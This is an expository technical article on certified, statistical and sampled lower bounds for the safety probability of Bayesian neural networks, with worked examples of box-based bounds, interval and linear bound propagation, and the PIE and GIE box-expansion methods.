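# How tight are certified lower bounds on a neural network's safety probability, and how to compare them

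## The safety probability and the kinds of number reported for it

The safety probability of a neural network is the probability that it meets a stated requirement, given a stated source of randomness in its weights, inputs or responses. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically. Because a network with such randomness can behave safely on one draw and unsafely on the next, verification researchers ask how probable safe behaviour is. They can seldom compute this probability exactly for networks of practical size, so they report one of three kinds of number: a proven lower bound, a lower bound that very likely holds, or an estimate that may be too high or too low.

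### Networks, specifications and posteriors

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and then applies a simple nonlinear function (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*). A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Different weights on the same layout give a different function. One of Bollig's examples has two inputs and three hidden nodes. With weights of 1, 0 and −1, it returns exactly the larger input. With a second set of weights, it returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, which is close to the larger input in each case. From here on, "weights" includes the biases, and *w* is the vector of all of them.

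Nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, so verification uses narrower requirements, called specifications. A specification consists of a set *T* of allowed inputs and a set *S* of safe outputs. A network meets the specification if it sends every input in *T* to an output in *S*. For an image classifier, *T* might hold every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and *S* every output in which the right class scores higher than the others. In one experiment in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020), the inputs describe an encounter between two aircraft, and the specification requires "descend" to be the top-scoring advice throughout a region of encounters. A specification doesn't cover inputs outside *T*, so the image classifier could meet the one above and still misclassify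 the same photograph turned upside down.

Training gives an ordinary neural network a single weight vector, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weight vectors. Its designer chooses a prior distribution, and Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data to give the posterior, the distribution over weights after training. Each draw from the posterior gives the weights of one ordinary network.

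Practitioners cannot compute the exact posterior for realistic networks, so they approximate it. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a normal distribution with its own mean and variance for each weight. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo replaces it with a finite collection of sampled weight vectors. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) uses the same symbol for both approximations and the exact posterior, but a proof about the normal approximation does not guarantee anything about the exact posterior.

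### "Every input" stands inside the probability

The 2020 paper by Wicker and colleagues defines the safety probability of a Bayesian network as

P_safe(*T*, *S*) = Prob over *w* [ for every *x* in *T*, f_w(*x*) is in *S* ]

where *w* comes from the posterior and f_w is the ordinary network with those weights. The order of operations matters: first draw the weights, then hold that single network to the whole of *T*. It counts as safe only if it passes everywhere. The definition puts no distribution on the inputs, so one bad input disqualifies a weight vector as thoroughly as a million would.

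Suppose a posterior has ten equally likely weight vectors, *T* has ten images, and each weight vector misclassifies just one image, different for each vector. Nine of the ten networks are right on any single image, so the probability of a correct answer is 0.9. But no weight vector classifies all ten images correctly, so P_safe is 0. Wicker and colleagues prove that P_safe is never higher than the lowest single-input probability in *T*, and this example shows that it can be much lower.

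Many Bayesian systems average predictions over the posterior before they answer, and P_safe does not measure the safety of that averaged decision. In the same case, if each of the ten networks puts all its confidence on one class, the average puts 0.9 on the right class for every image, and the system makes no mistakes. In their 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues call this property of the averaged decision "decision robustness" and bound it separately. P_safe concerns the individual networks a draw can produce, and neither property is a good guide to the other.

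P_safe is occasionally easy to work out. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) uses a toy network with two weights, each with an independent standard normal distribution. The network multiplies the input by the first weight, applies ReLU, multiplies by the second weight and applies ReLU again. The only allowed input is 1, and a safe output is at most 1. The network breaks this specification only when both weights are positive and their product exceeds 1. Numerical integration gives that event a probability of about 0.052, so P_safe is about 0.948. The weight vectors that meet the specification form the safe weight set, and P_safe is the posterior probability of that set. The set's boundary is easy to draw with two weights and one input, but impossible to draw with a million weights and a continuum of inputs.

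### Random inputs and random responses

Other researchers fix the weights and let the input vary. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, study the probability of a given kind of output when inputs follow a known distribution. One application is fairness, where a hiring network passes if its probability of accepting a disadvantaged applicant is at least, for example, 0.8 times its probability of accepting an advantaged one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, study controllers whose inputs carry Gaussian noise. Because this noise is unbounded, requiring every possible input to be safe would mean requiring safety over the whole input space, so it is more sensible to ask for a probability.

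This second probability does not require the network to be safe on every input. A fixed network that fails on one input in a thousand, weighted by the input distribution, has a safety probability of 0.999. If the same network is drawn from a Bayesian posterior, a single failing input in *T* makes it count as unsafe.

The third case is a language model with a fixed prompt. The model samples its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from probabilities that its weights determine, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. The safety probability is the chance that a response is acceptable, for instance that it contains no working instructions for a weapon. There is only one allowed input, but the set of safe outputs is much harder to specify than a few inequalities between class scores.

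A reported safety probability of 0.95 can mean that 5% of the posterior's weight vectors have at least one failing input, that 5% of random inputs fail, or that 5% of responses fail. These figures can't be converted into one another.

### Three numbers for one network

Imagine a Bayesian network of realistic size whose P_safe is 0.95, a value hidden from the three teams that study it.

The first team looks for regions of weight space in which every weight vector is safe. It proves that each region is safe by bound propagation, which passes guaranteed ranges through the network layer by layer, and then adds up the posterior probability of the regions. The total, 0.70, is a certified lower bound, meaning the team has proved that P_safe is at least 0.70. Such a method can still use random sampling. The 2020 algorithm of Wicker and colleagues draws weight vectors to decide where to look, and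 an unlucky draw makes the bound looser but still valid.

The second team draws 500 weight vectors from the posterior and tests each one. Assuming its test is exact, the team finds 480 safe and reports 480/500, or 0.96. This sampled estimate happens to be too high, but another 500 draws could easily have given one that was too low.

The third team applies a standard confidence interval formula to the same 500 results and gets a statistical lower bound of about 0.94 at 95% confidence. The 95% describes the procedure, so if the team repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95% of the bounds it got would lie at or below P_safe. This one does, but the team cannot know that. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound", whereas sound methods never certify anything false. Wicker and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction between bounds that hold with probability 1 − δ,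 for a small δ that the user picks, and bounds that hold with probability 1.

The gap of a lower bound is the safety probability minus the bound, so a smaller gap means a tighter bound. The gap is 0.25 for the first team and about 0.01 for the third. However, the third team's bound is a different kind of claim, because it has a small chance of being false. If an engineer can accept that chance, 0.94 is far more useful. If the application requires a guarantee over the whole posterior, only the 0.70 bound is available, and it cannot show that the network meets a requirement of P_safe of at least 0.9, even though the network does meet it.

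Except in imaginary examples, P_safe is unknown, so the gap between it and a certified lower bound is unknown too. But since P_safe cannot exceed 1, the gap is at most 1 minus the bound. And for two certified bounds on the same P_safe, the difference between the gaps equals the difference between the bounds. For the aircraft specification above, Wicker and colleagues obtained certified bounds of 0.9739 and 0.9798 from two forms of bound propagation. Both are correct, but the second has a gap smaller by 0.0059, whatever the true value of P_safe, and its gap is at most 0.0202. A bound of 0.70 is much less helpful, because its gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.30.

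A certified lower bound can be correct but uninformative. Probabilities are never negative, so 0 is a correct certified lower bound for every network and every specification, and it takes no computation. It gives no information about a network's safety because it is equally correct for a network that never fails and one that always does. The 2023 paper states the task as finding "non-trivial" bounds on P_safe, which excludes 0 as a lower bound.

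For the same reason, a low bound is not evidence that a network is unsafe. A certified bound of 0.05 would be correct for the imaginary network. In the first team's result, 0.30 of the posterior probability lies outside the certified regions. Of this, 0.25 belongs to safe weight vectors that the method failed to certify and 0.05 to unsafe ones, but this split can't be worked out from the bound of 0.70. Wicker and colleagues point out that their method is sound but not complete, so it can fail to prove a specification that holds, whereas a complete method would settle every case given enough time. Showing that a network is unsafe requires other evidence, such as weight vectors with inputs on which they fail, or a low certified upper bound on P_safe.

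### Why exact computation is out of reach

A weight vector belongs to the safe weight set if no input in *T* leads to an output outside *S*. Each ReLU in the network either passes its input on or replaces it with zero. For a fixed pattern of these choices, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, which has fast algorithms, can determine whether any input that produces the pattern leads to an output outside *S*. But a network with *n* ReLUs can have up to 2^*n* patterns to check.

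Deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete. A correct guess is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds the answer in reasonable time on all instances as networks grow, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The usual citation is a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in its proof and repaired them. They prove hardness by turning a logical formula into a network, with small groups of nodes acting as "not", "or" and "and", so that some input reaches the target output exactly when the formula can be made true. They also show that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks only four nodes wide, if their depth may grow.

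Papers on Bayesian networks often describe checking safety as NP-complete, which is slightly imprecise. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) places the problem of deciding whether all inputs are safe in coNP, the class of problems whose complements are in NP. The distinction makes little practical difference, because an algorithm that decides whether all inputs are safe also decides whether an unsafe input exists, and vice versa.

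P_safe is at least as hard to compute as this single check, because an ordinary network is in effect a Bayesian network whose posterior puts all its probability on one weight vector. Its P_safe is 1 if that vector is safe and 0 if not. A real posterior spreads over a continuum of vectors, and Batten and colleagues conclude that exact calculation is infeasible even for networks of moderate size. Each of the second team's 500 tests is also an instance of the hard problem.

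The exact problem is still hard when the inputs are uniformly distributed. It is then complete for #P, the class of problems that require counting solutions rather than only deciding whether one exists. Boetius and colleagues caution that hardness results like these concern the worst case and do not determine which particular problems a good algorithm can solve in practice.

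## How boxes of safe weights give a certified lower bound

Drawing a safe network from the posterior means drawing a weight vector from the safe weight set, *H*, so P_safe is the posterior probability of *H*. Wicker and colleagues write this as

P_safe(*T*, *S*) = ∫_H q(*w*) d*w*

where q is the posterior density. From here on, the mass of a set means its posterior probability.

This identity lets us bound P_safe from below, even though nobody can compute *H* for a realistic network. If a verifier proves that every weight vector in some set is safe, that set lies inside *H*, so its mass cannot exceed P_safe. The proof requires no knowledge of the weights outside the set, so a method can choose its candidate sets in any way, even by guessing.

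Verified sets of safe weights can also be used to filter the weights a controller samples. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) computes weight sets for networks that control a system, such that every run of the system is safe as long as the weights come from the set. The controller can then reject any sampled weight vector outside the set. Rejection changes the distribution of the weights, whereas a lower bound on P_safe measures how much of the original posterior is provably safe.

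### The mass of one box

Wicker and colleagues build their candidate sets from boxes. A box gives each weight its own interval, from *l_j* to *u_j* for weight number *j*, and contains every weight vector whose coordinates all lie in their intervals. If the posterior gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean μ_j and variance Σ_j, the mass of the box is a product with one factor per weight:

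P(box) = ∏_j ½ [ erf( (μ_j − l_j) / √(2Σ_j) ) − erf( (μ_j − u_j) / √(2Σ_j) ) ]

Here erf is the error function, which any numerical library can evaluate. Each factor is the probability that one normally distributed weight falls in its interval. For a standard normal weight and the interval from −1 to 1, the factor is ½ [erf(0.707) − erf(−0.707)], or 0.683. A box with two such weights has a mass of 0.683 × 0.683, or 0.466.

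The product formula requires independent weights. If the posterior has correlated weights, Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating the integral by random sampling. The box is still proven safe, but its estimated mass has sampling error, so the total is a statistical lower bound unless the user computes the mass with a method with a guaranteed error bound.

The calculation is simpler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which represents the posterior by a finite collection of weight vectors. Wicker and colleagues (2023) shrink each box to a single weight vector, so the box's mass is that vector's probability. With 500 equally weighted vectors, each one that passes the test adds 0.002 to the bound.

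### The static-box method

The 2020 algorithm of Wicker and colleagues works as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it. The interval for each weight extends equally far above and below the drawn value, by a fixed multiple of that weight's posterior spread. The user chooses the multiple, called the weight margin and written γ, before the run, and it stays the same for every box.
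3. Pass the box and the input set *T* through the network together by bound propagation. This gives a range that contains every output the networks in the box can produce on *T*. If the whole range lies in *S*, keep the box. Otherwise discard it.
4. After *N* draws, merge the boxes that overlap, so that no mass counts twice.
5. Add up the masses.

The papers differ on what "spread" means in step 2. The 2020 paper multiplies γ by the variance of each weight, while Batten and colleagues describe the same method with standard deviations. For a weight with a standard deviation of 0.001, a margin of 3 gives a half-width of 0.000003 using the variance and 0.003 using the standard deviation. Both choices give a correct bound because step 3 tests whatever box it receives, but to reproduce a result, you need to know which one the code uses.

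The two-weight network from the previous section illustrates the steps. Its output is ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁)), which is safe up to 1, and both weights are standard normal. The numbers below were calculated for this report. With γ = 1, a first draw of (0, 0) gives a box from −1 to 1 in both weights. No output in this box exceeds 1, so it passes, with a mass of 0.466. A second draw of (−1, 0.5) gives a box from −2 to 0 in w₁ and from −0.5 to 1.5 in w₂. This box also passes, because the inner ReLU returns 0 whenever w₁ is not positive. Its mass is 0.477 × 0.625, or 0.298.

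Suppose the third draw is (1.2, 0.4). This weight vector is safe because its output is 0.48, but its box extends to (2.2, 1.4), where the output is 3.08. The method therefore discards the whole box, and the safe draw adds nothing to the bound. A smaller margin would have let this box pass, but it would also have shrunk the two boxes that did pass.

The two surviving boxes overlap, and the overlap of two boxes is always a box. Here it runs from −1 to 0 in w₁ and from −0.5 to 1 in w₂, so its mass is 0.341 × 0.533 = 0.182. The certified lower bound is therefore 0.466 + 0.298 − 0.182 = 0.582.

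Merging these two boxes into the smallest box that holds both would be a mistake. The merged box runs from −2 to 1 in w₁ and from −1 to 1.5 in w₂. It has a mass of 0.634, but it contains (0.9, 1.4), which is in neither original box and gives an unsafe output of 1.26. Here 0.634 is below the true value of 0.948, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this. Batten and colleagues found an error of this kind in the published code for the 2020 method, though not in the method itself.

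With many boxes, exact accounting for overlaps becomes laborious. The inclusion–exclusion principle adds the masses of the single boxes, subtracts those of all pairwise overlaps, adds back those of all triple overlaps, and so on. Wicker and colleagues (2023) stop this sum early, using inequalities named after the statistician Carlo Bonferroni. A sum that stops after the pairwise overlaps can't exceed the true mass of the union:

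P(union) ≥ Σ_i P(H_i) − Σ_{i<j} P(H_i ∩ H_j)

where H_1, H_2 and so on are the boxes that passed. (The formula in their appendix has its signs reversed.) Stopping early saves work and keeps the bound correct, but lowers it when more than two boxes share the same region.

The bound depends on both the number of draws, *N*, and the margin, γ, which sets the width of the boxes. In their 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues trained a network on 50 noisy points around the curve *y* = *x*³ and computed a lower bound on the probability that its output stays between −5 and 5 for every input between −0.2 and 0.2. The bound rose with more draws and, over the margins they tried, with wider boxes. Widening the boxes can't keep raising the bound indefinitely, because boxes that are too wide fail the test.

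### Testing a box with intervals

To keep a box, the method must prove a statement about infinitely many networks and, usually, infinitely many inputs. Interval bound propagation (IBP) does this with ordinary arithmetic on interval endpoints.

In a network with fixed weights, only the values at the nodes vary. When the weights vary too, each layer multiplies one uncertain number by another. For a weight *W* between *W^L* and *W^U* and a node value *z* between *z^L* and *z^U*, the smallest and largest products occur at the corners:

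*W^L z^L*, *W^L z^U*, *W^U z^L*, *W^U z^U*

If one factor is fixed, the product is linear in the other, so its smallest and largest values occur at the ends of that factor's interval. The same is true with the factors swapped, so the smallest and largest products over both intervals occur where both factors are at endpoints. With *W* between −1 and 2 and *z* between 0 and 3, the four endpoint products are 0, −3, 0 and 6, so *Wz* lies between −3 and 6.

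For each node in the next layer, IBP adds the smallest products and the smallest bias to get a lower bound, and the largest products and the largest bias to get an upper bound. It then applies the activation function to both bounds, which is valid because common activation functions never decrease as their input rises. Wicker and colleagues (2023) also cover functions that rise and fall, by splitting them into pieces that only rise or only fall. Repeating these steps through the last layer gives an interval for each output that is guaranteed to contain every value the network can take on *T* with weights in the box.

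The last step compares these intervals with the specification. Wicker and colleagues describe *S* by linear inequalities, such as "the score of class A minus the score of class B is at least 0". Subtracting the two output intervals can give too loose a bound. Suppose one hidden node has a value *z* between 0 and 1, class A scores 2*z* and class B scores *z*. The scores lie between 0 and 2 and between 0 and 1, so subtracting the intervals gives a lower bound of −1 on the difference. Combining the last layer's weights with the inequality first gives 2*z* − *z*, which is *z* and never negative. Wicker and colleagues do this to improve the test while keeping it correct.

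IBP also needs the input set to be a box. If *T* has another shape, a box that encloses it can be used instead, since a network that is safe on the whole box is also safe on *T*. For the aircraft networks, two of the input sets consist of three separate boxes. Wicker and colleagues compute a bound for each box and combine them with the union bound: the chance of failing somewhere is at most the sum of the chances of failing in each box. Three bounds of 0.99 would therefore give 0.97 for the whole set.

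### Testing a box with linear functions

IBP can fail on a box that is safe, because an interval at one node contains no information about the values at other nodes. The following small network, with figures from the author's own calculation, shows the problem. It has one input *x* between 0 and 1, two hidden ReLU nodes and one output:

y = v₁ · ReLU(a₁x) + v₂ · ReLU(a₂x)

In the box, a₁, a₂ and v₁ each range from 0.9 to 1.1, and v₂ ranges from −1.1 to −0.9. An output is safe if it is at most 0.5. The largest output anywhere in the box is 1.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.40, so every weight vector in the box is safe.

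IBP bounds both hidden nodes between 0 and 1.1. Its upper bound is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 for the first product and 0 for the second, so its upper bound on the output is 1.21 and the box fails. But the output could reach 1.21 only if *x* were 1 at the first node and 0 at the second, and both nodes receive the same *x*.

Linear bound propagation (LBP) avoids this error by keeping *x* in the calculation. It bounds each node's value below and above with linear functions of the inputs and weights instead of numbers. The first hidden node is at most 1.1*x* and the second is at least 0.9*x*. The output is therefore at most 1.1 × 1.1*x* − 0.9 × 0.9*x* = 0.40*x*, which is never more than 0.40, so the box passes.

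Two operations in a network are nonlinear, and LBP has to bound each of them above and below by linear functions. One is the activation function. If a ReLU's input ζ lies between −1 and 1, the line ½ζ + ½ lies on or above the ReLU over that interval, and the constant 0 lies on or below it. The upper line touches the ReLU at both ends of the interval, but at ζ = 0 it gives 0.5 where the true value is 0.

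The other is the product of a weight and a node value, which is linear only when the weights are fixed. For this, Wicker and colleagues use inequalities published by Garth McCormick in 1976. Since *W* − *W^L* and *z* − *z^L* are both at least 0, their product is at least 0 too. Multiplying out and rearranging gives a lower bound:

*Wz* ≥ *W^L z* + *W z^L* − *W^L z^L*

The same reasoning with *W^U* − *W* in place of *W* − *W^L* gives an upper bound:

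*Wz* ≤ *W^U z* + *W z^L* − *W^U z^L*

The right-hand sides contain no product of two varying quantities, so LBP can substitute the linear functions from the previous layer for *z*. It repeats this through the network until it has linear functions of the original input and all the weights. The minimum and maximum of a linear function over a box are easy to find, because the sign of each coordinate's coefficient determines which end of its interval to use.

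The error in the lower bound on *Wz* is exactly (*W* − *W^L*)(*z* − *z^L*). It can be as large as the product of the two interval widths, so halving both widths cuts the largest possible error to a quarter. This is one reason small boxes are easier to certify. Errors also build up with depth, because each layer's lines enclose the previous layer's lines rather than the true values.

LBP usually gives higher bounds than IBP and takes longer. In the *y* = *x*³ example, the LBP bounds were always slightly tighter.

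### A bound worked out by hand

The two-weight network is small enough that we can compare a bound with the true value. Batten and colleagues use it to draw the areas that different methods cover, but they give no masses. The masses below were calculated for this report.

A single box from −1 to 1 in both weights certifies 0.466, less than half of the true value of about 0.948. Most of the missing probability is easy to recover with two boxes that have infinitely long sides. If w₁ is zero or negative, the first ReLU returns 0 and the output is 0 whatever w₂ is. If w₁ is positive and w₂ is not, the second ReLU returns 0. In the remaining quarter of the plane, both weights are positive and the output is w₁ times w₂. A box in this quarter is safe if the product at its upper right corner is at most 1.

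| Region | Largest output | Mass | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ ≤ 0, any w₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| w₁ > 0, w₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.750 |
| w₁ and w₂ both from 0 to 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.3413 × 0.3413 = 0.1165 | 0.867 |
| w₁ from 1 to 2, w₂ from 0 to 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0.1359 × 0.1915 = 0.0260 | 0.893 |
| w₁ from 0 to 0.5, w₂ from 1 to 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.1915 × 0.1359 = 0.0260 | 0.919 |

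The regions meet only along their edges, which have no mass, so we can add their masses without correction. The first three regions give a certified lower bound of 0.867, with a gap of about 0.081. The last two raise the bound to 0.919 and cut the gap to about 0.029.

The remaining mass lies between the boxes and the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Another box, with w₁ from 1 to 1.5 and w₂ from 0.5 to 2/3, fits exactly under the curve. Together with its mirror image, it adds only 0.010, for a total of 0.929. Adding more, smaller boxes would bring the total arbitrarily close to 0.948, but no finite number would reach it, because boxes can only approach the curve in steps.

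### Three sources of looseness

The gap in a box-based bound can come from safe weights that no box covers, from safe boxes that the verifier fails to prove safe, and from boxes whose shape doesn't fit the safe set. These causes need different fixes.

Much of the gap in the short run above, where two boxes certified 0.582, comes from safe weights that no box covers. More draws would narrow the gap, and in this network unlimited draws would eventually fill the safe set. This is because IBP is exact here (each weight appears only once in the formula) and any safe weight vector is the upper right corner of a safe box of the required size.

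Neither condition holds in general. Wicker and colleagues (2023) warn that their bounds need not converge to P_safe as the number of draws grows, because bound propagation overestimates the range of outputs. In the four-weight example, for instance, IBP rejects the safe box every time the sampler proposes it. Smaller boxes inside it would fail too, because the error comes from the range of *x*. Even with every weight fixed, IBP's upper end is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which is above the limit of 0.5. To count the box's probability in the bound, the verifier has to keep track of *x*, as LBP does, or split the range of *x* into short pieces and test each one.

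The boxes' sides must run parallel to the axes, so filling the space near a curved or slanted boundary takes many small boxes. In the static-box method, every box also has the same dimensions, so none fits where the safe set is narrower than the box in some direction. Instead of using a fixed size, Batten and colleagues enlarge each box until verification fails.

These problems grow quickly with the number of weights. Batten and colleagues consider a single box that extends λ standard deviations each way from the posterior mean, the best centre for a box of that size. If a normal variable falls within λ standard deviations of its mean with probability p_λ, the box has a mass of p_λ to the power *k* for a network with *k* weights. For λ = 3, p_λ is about 0.997, but with 1,000 weights the mass of the box is less than 0.08.

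A static box typically has less mass than a box centred on the mean, because its centre is a random draw. With 1,000 weights and the same half-width of three standard deviations, a box around a typical draw has a mass of around 10⁻¹⁶ (author's calculation). Being off-centre reduces the probability of each weight's interval only slightly on average, but the box's mass is the product of all 1,000 probabilities.

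The sources disagree on how far extra draws can make up for this. Wicker and colleagues (2023) write that the number of draws must grow quadratically with the number of hidden neurons to keep the same error. Batten and colleagues argue that it would take exponentially many boxes. For boxes of fixed width, the arithmetic supports Batten and colleagues. With 10,000 weights and λ = 3, even a perfectly centred box has a mass of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹², so a bound of 0.9 would need at least 500 billion safe, non-overlapping boxes.

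In large networks, a useful bound therefore needs boxes that are wide in every coordinate. The required width grows slowly with the number of weights. By the same formula, a single centred box with a mass of 0.9 must extend about 3.9 standard deviations each way for 1,000 weights and about 5.3 for a million. Proving this box safe is harder, because bound propagation must allow all million weights to take their worst values together. The difficulty depends on the posterior. Batten and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.00001 for the digit-recognition networks they reused from the 2020 paper, so 5.3 standard deviations would move each weight by only about 0.00005. With a standard deviation of 0.001, as in two networks they trained themselves, the same box would be a hundred times wider in every coordinate.

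## What a proof of greater tightness establishes

Batten and colleagues developed two methods that enlarge each box for as long as the verifier accepts it. In their abstract, they report a proof that the new bounds are tighter than those of the state of the art, meaning the static-box method. "Provably tighter" can mean at least four things, and proving one seldom proves the others.

### Four meanings of "provably tighter"

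Dominance means that a new method's bound is at least as high as an old method's on every problem that meets the theorem's conditions, though the two may be equal on all of them. Strict improvement means that the new bound is higher, either on all of these problems or on ones that the theorem identifies. Neither property limits how far the new bound can be below the true safety probability, P_safe. If P_safe is 0.95 and the old bound is 0.001, a new bound of 0.002 is a strict improvement but is still 0.948 too low.

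Convergence compares a method with the true value instead of with a rival. A method converges if its gap falls below any chosen tolerance, given enough computation. For networks with random inputs, Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm stops with an interval that contains the safety probability and is narrower than a tolerance the user picks. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) prove that if a ReLU network meets a required probability, their method eventually confirms it. A convergent method can still have a much larger gap than a faster rival at every practical time limit.

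A theorem can show that no method reaches the same precision with less work. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove one for language models in *BEAVER*, counting work as the number of times the model is run. In their theorem, precision is a limit on the probability of each piece of text left unresolved, not on the gap.

Dominance is the easiest of the four to obtain. If two certified lower bounds are both correct, so is the higher one, so anyone can dominate an old method by running it alongside a new one and reporting the higher bound. This takes as much computation as both methods combined. A dominance theorem therefore matters most when the new method gives much higher bounds or adds little computation, but the theorem usually doesn't establish either.

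### How PIE and GIE enlarge a box

Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE) works as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector *w* from the posterior.
2. Build a box that extends λ standard deviations each way from *w* in every coordinate, and test it. The user chooses λ, the starting width. If the box fails, move on to the next draw.
3. If it passes, test boxes that extend 2λ standard deviations, then 3λ, and so on, until one fails.
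4. Keep the last box that passed.
5. After all the draws, compute the mass of the union of the kept boxes.

The two-weight network shows the effect. Its output is ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁)), outputs up to 1 are safe, and both weights are standard normal. With λ = 0.5 and a draw of (0, 0), PIE first tests the box from −0.5 to 0.5 in each weight, where the largest output is 0.25. The box from −1 to 1 also passes, since its largest output is exactly 1, but the box from −1.5 to 1.5 reaches 2.25 and fails. PIE therefore keeps the box from −1 to 1, which has a mass of 0.466, compared with 0.147 for the static box of the same starting width.

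PIE widens a box equally in every direction, even if only one direction leads to unsafe weights. Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE) is meant to avoid unsafe directions. Batten and colleagues define the safe outputs by one linear inequality, **a** · *y* ≥ *b*, which might require the right class to score at least as high as one particular other class. GIE computes the gradient of the safety score **a** · f_w(*x*) with respect to the weights, at the drawn weights and the central input. If the gradient is positive for a weight, raising that weight makes the network safer, so the box extends further up in that coordinate. If it is negative, the box extends further down, and if it is zero, the box extends further both ways.

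A second setting, the gradient scaling factor ρ, controls how far the longer reach exceeds the ordinary one. The calculations below use λ standard deviations for the ordinary reach and (1 + ρ)λ for the longer one. Like PIE, GIE then multiplies all the reaches by 2, 3 and so on, and keeps the last box that passes.

Suppose the sampled weights in the two-weight network are (0.3, 0.3), with λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5. The output is the product of the weights, so lowering either weight makes the network safer. PIE keeps a box from −0.2 to 0.8 in both weights, with a mass of 0.135. GIE keeps one from −0.45 to 0.8, with a mass of 0.213. Neither box can expand again, because the next upper corner would be (1.3, 1.3), where the output is 1.69.

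Either method can use any sound verifier. Batten and colleagues chose LBP for its speed. PIE works with any posterior, while GIE requires a continuous one.

### The proof for PIE

In Proposition 3.1, Batten and colleagues claim that the bounds from PIE and GIE are at least as high as the static-box bound for the same draws and the same λ. The proof for PIE takes a few lines.

Let w_1, …, w_N be the draws, and let B_i be the box that extends λ standard deviations each way from w_i. The static-box method tests every B_i once and keeps those that pass. Call the union of the kept boxes *A*. PIE's first test on draw *i* is also a test of B_i. If B_i passes, PIE keeps either B_i or a larger box around it. Every box in *A* therefore lies inside PIE's verified set, *C*. A set cannot have less mass than a part of itself, and *C* contains only safe weights, so

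P(*A*) ≤ P(*C*) ≤ P_safe

(The printed proof has the network's output in the integrals where the posterior density belongs, but this slip doesn't affect the argument.)

The argument requires nothing specific to neural networks, normal distributions or LBP. The verifier only has to always return the same answer for the same box. Soundness matters only for the second inequality, which makes the number a valid bound.

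If the static bound converges to P_safe on some problem, the PIE bound must converge too, because it lies between the static bound and P_safe. Both converge in the two-weight network with IBP, where unlimited draws fill the safe set. But PIE cannot certify a box that its verifier rejects. In the four-weight network of the previous section, IBP rejects every box around a weight vector in the region studied there, so PIE with IBP gains nothing in that region.

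### The conditions of the proof

The proposition compares the methods on identical draws. In separate runs, PIE could draw less favorable samples and return a smaller bound than the static method. But because both methods draw from the same posterior, PIE's bound is still at least as high on average, and at least as likely to reach any given level, when the number of draws is the same.

The verifier must also be the same. In the four-weight network, the static-box method with LBP certifies a box that PIE with IBP cannot.

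The starting width matters more in practice. The table gives the author's own calculations for the two-weight network with a single draw at (0, 0).

| Starting width λ | Mass of static box | Half-width PIE keeps | Mass of PIE box | PIE's verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 1.0 | 0.466 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 0.097 | 0.8 | 0.332 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.147 | 1.0 | 0.466 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 0.466 | 1.0 | 0.466 | 2 |

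Within each row, PIE's box has at least as much mass as the static box, as the proposition implies. But PIE's box in one row can have less mass than the static box in another. PIE with λ = 0.4 tests half-widths of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, so it skips 1.0 and ends with a mass of 0.332, while the static box with λ = 1 has a mass of 0.466.

Batten and colleagues compared the static method with their own at different widths. They chose the static width by grid search and started their own methods from a small width, which they recommend because a large λ makes the later steps coarse. This is a sensible way to use each method, but the proposition does not cover it, so the case for PIE in that setting depends on the measurements.

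If the tuned static width is a whole multiple of PIE's starting width, dominance holds again, provided that the verifier accepts every smaller box inside a box it accepts. IBP does, because narrower input intervals never produce wider output intervals. LBP may reject a smaller box, because it may choose different bounding lines for it.

The proof's fourth condition is that the masses of both unions are computed exactly. With the shortcut from the previous section, which stops after subtracting the pairwise overlaps, enlarging the boxes can lower the reported bound.

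In the following example, also the author's own, the network's output is its single weight, which has a standard normal distribution, and outputs from −3 to 3 are safe. The draws are −1, 0 and 1, and λ is 0.5. The three static boxes meet only at their ends and have a total mass of 0.866. PIE enlarges them to the intervals from −3 to 1, −3 to 3 and −1 to 3, whose union has a mass of 0.997. Because these intervals overlap heavily, the shortcut gives only 0.31, which is still a correct lower bound but far below the static boxes' 0.866. A user can avoid this problem by also computing the mass of the largest single box, 0.997 here, and reporting the higher figure.

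### What does not follow

The proposition uses a "less than or equal to" sign, so it allows PIE to gain nothing. This happens in the last row of the table, where the static width is already as large as the draw permits, so PIE makes a second verifier call and ends with the same box. The abstract's word "tighter" is stronger than the proposition because it implies a strict gain. A strict gain requires at least one box to expand into an area that has positive mass and that no static box covers. With a normal posterior, any uncovered area of positive volume has positive mass. If the posterior is a finite collection of sampled weight vectors, a larger box adds nothing unless it contains another of those vectors.

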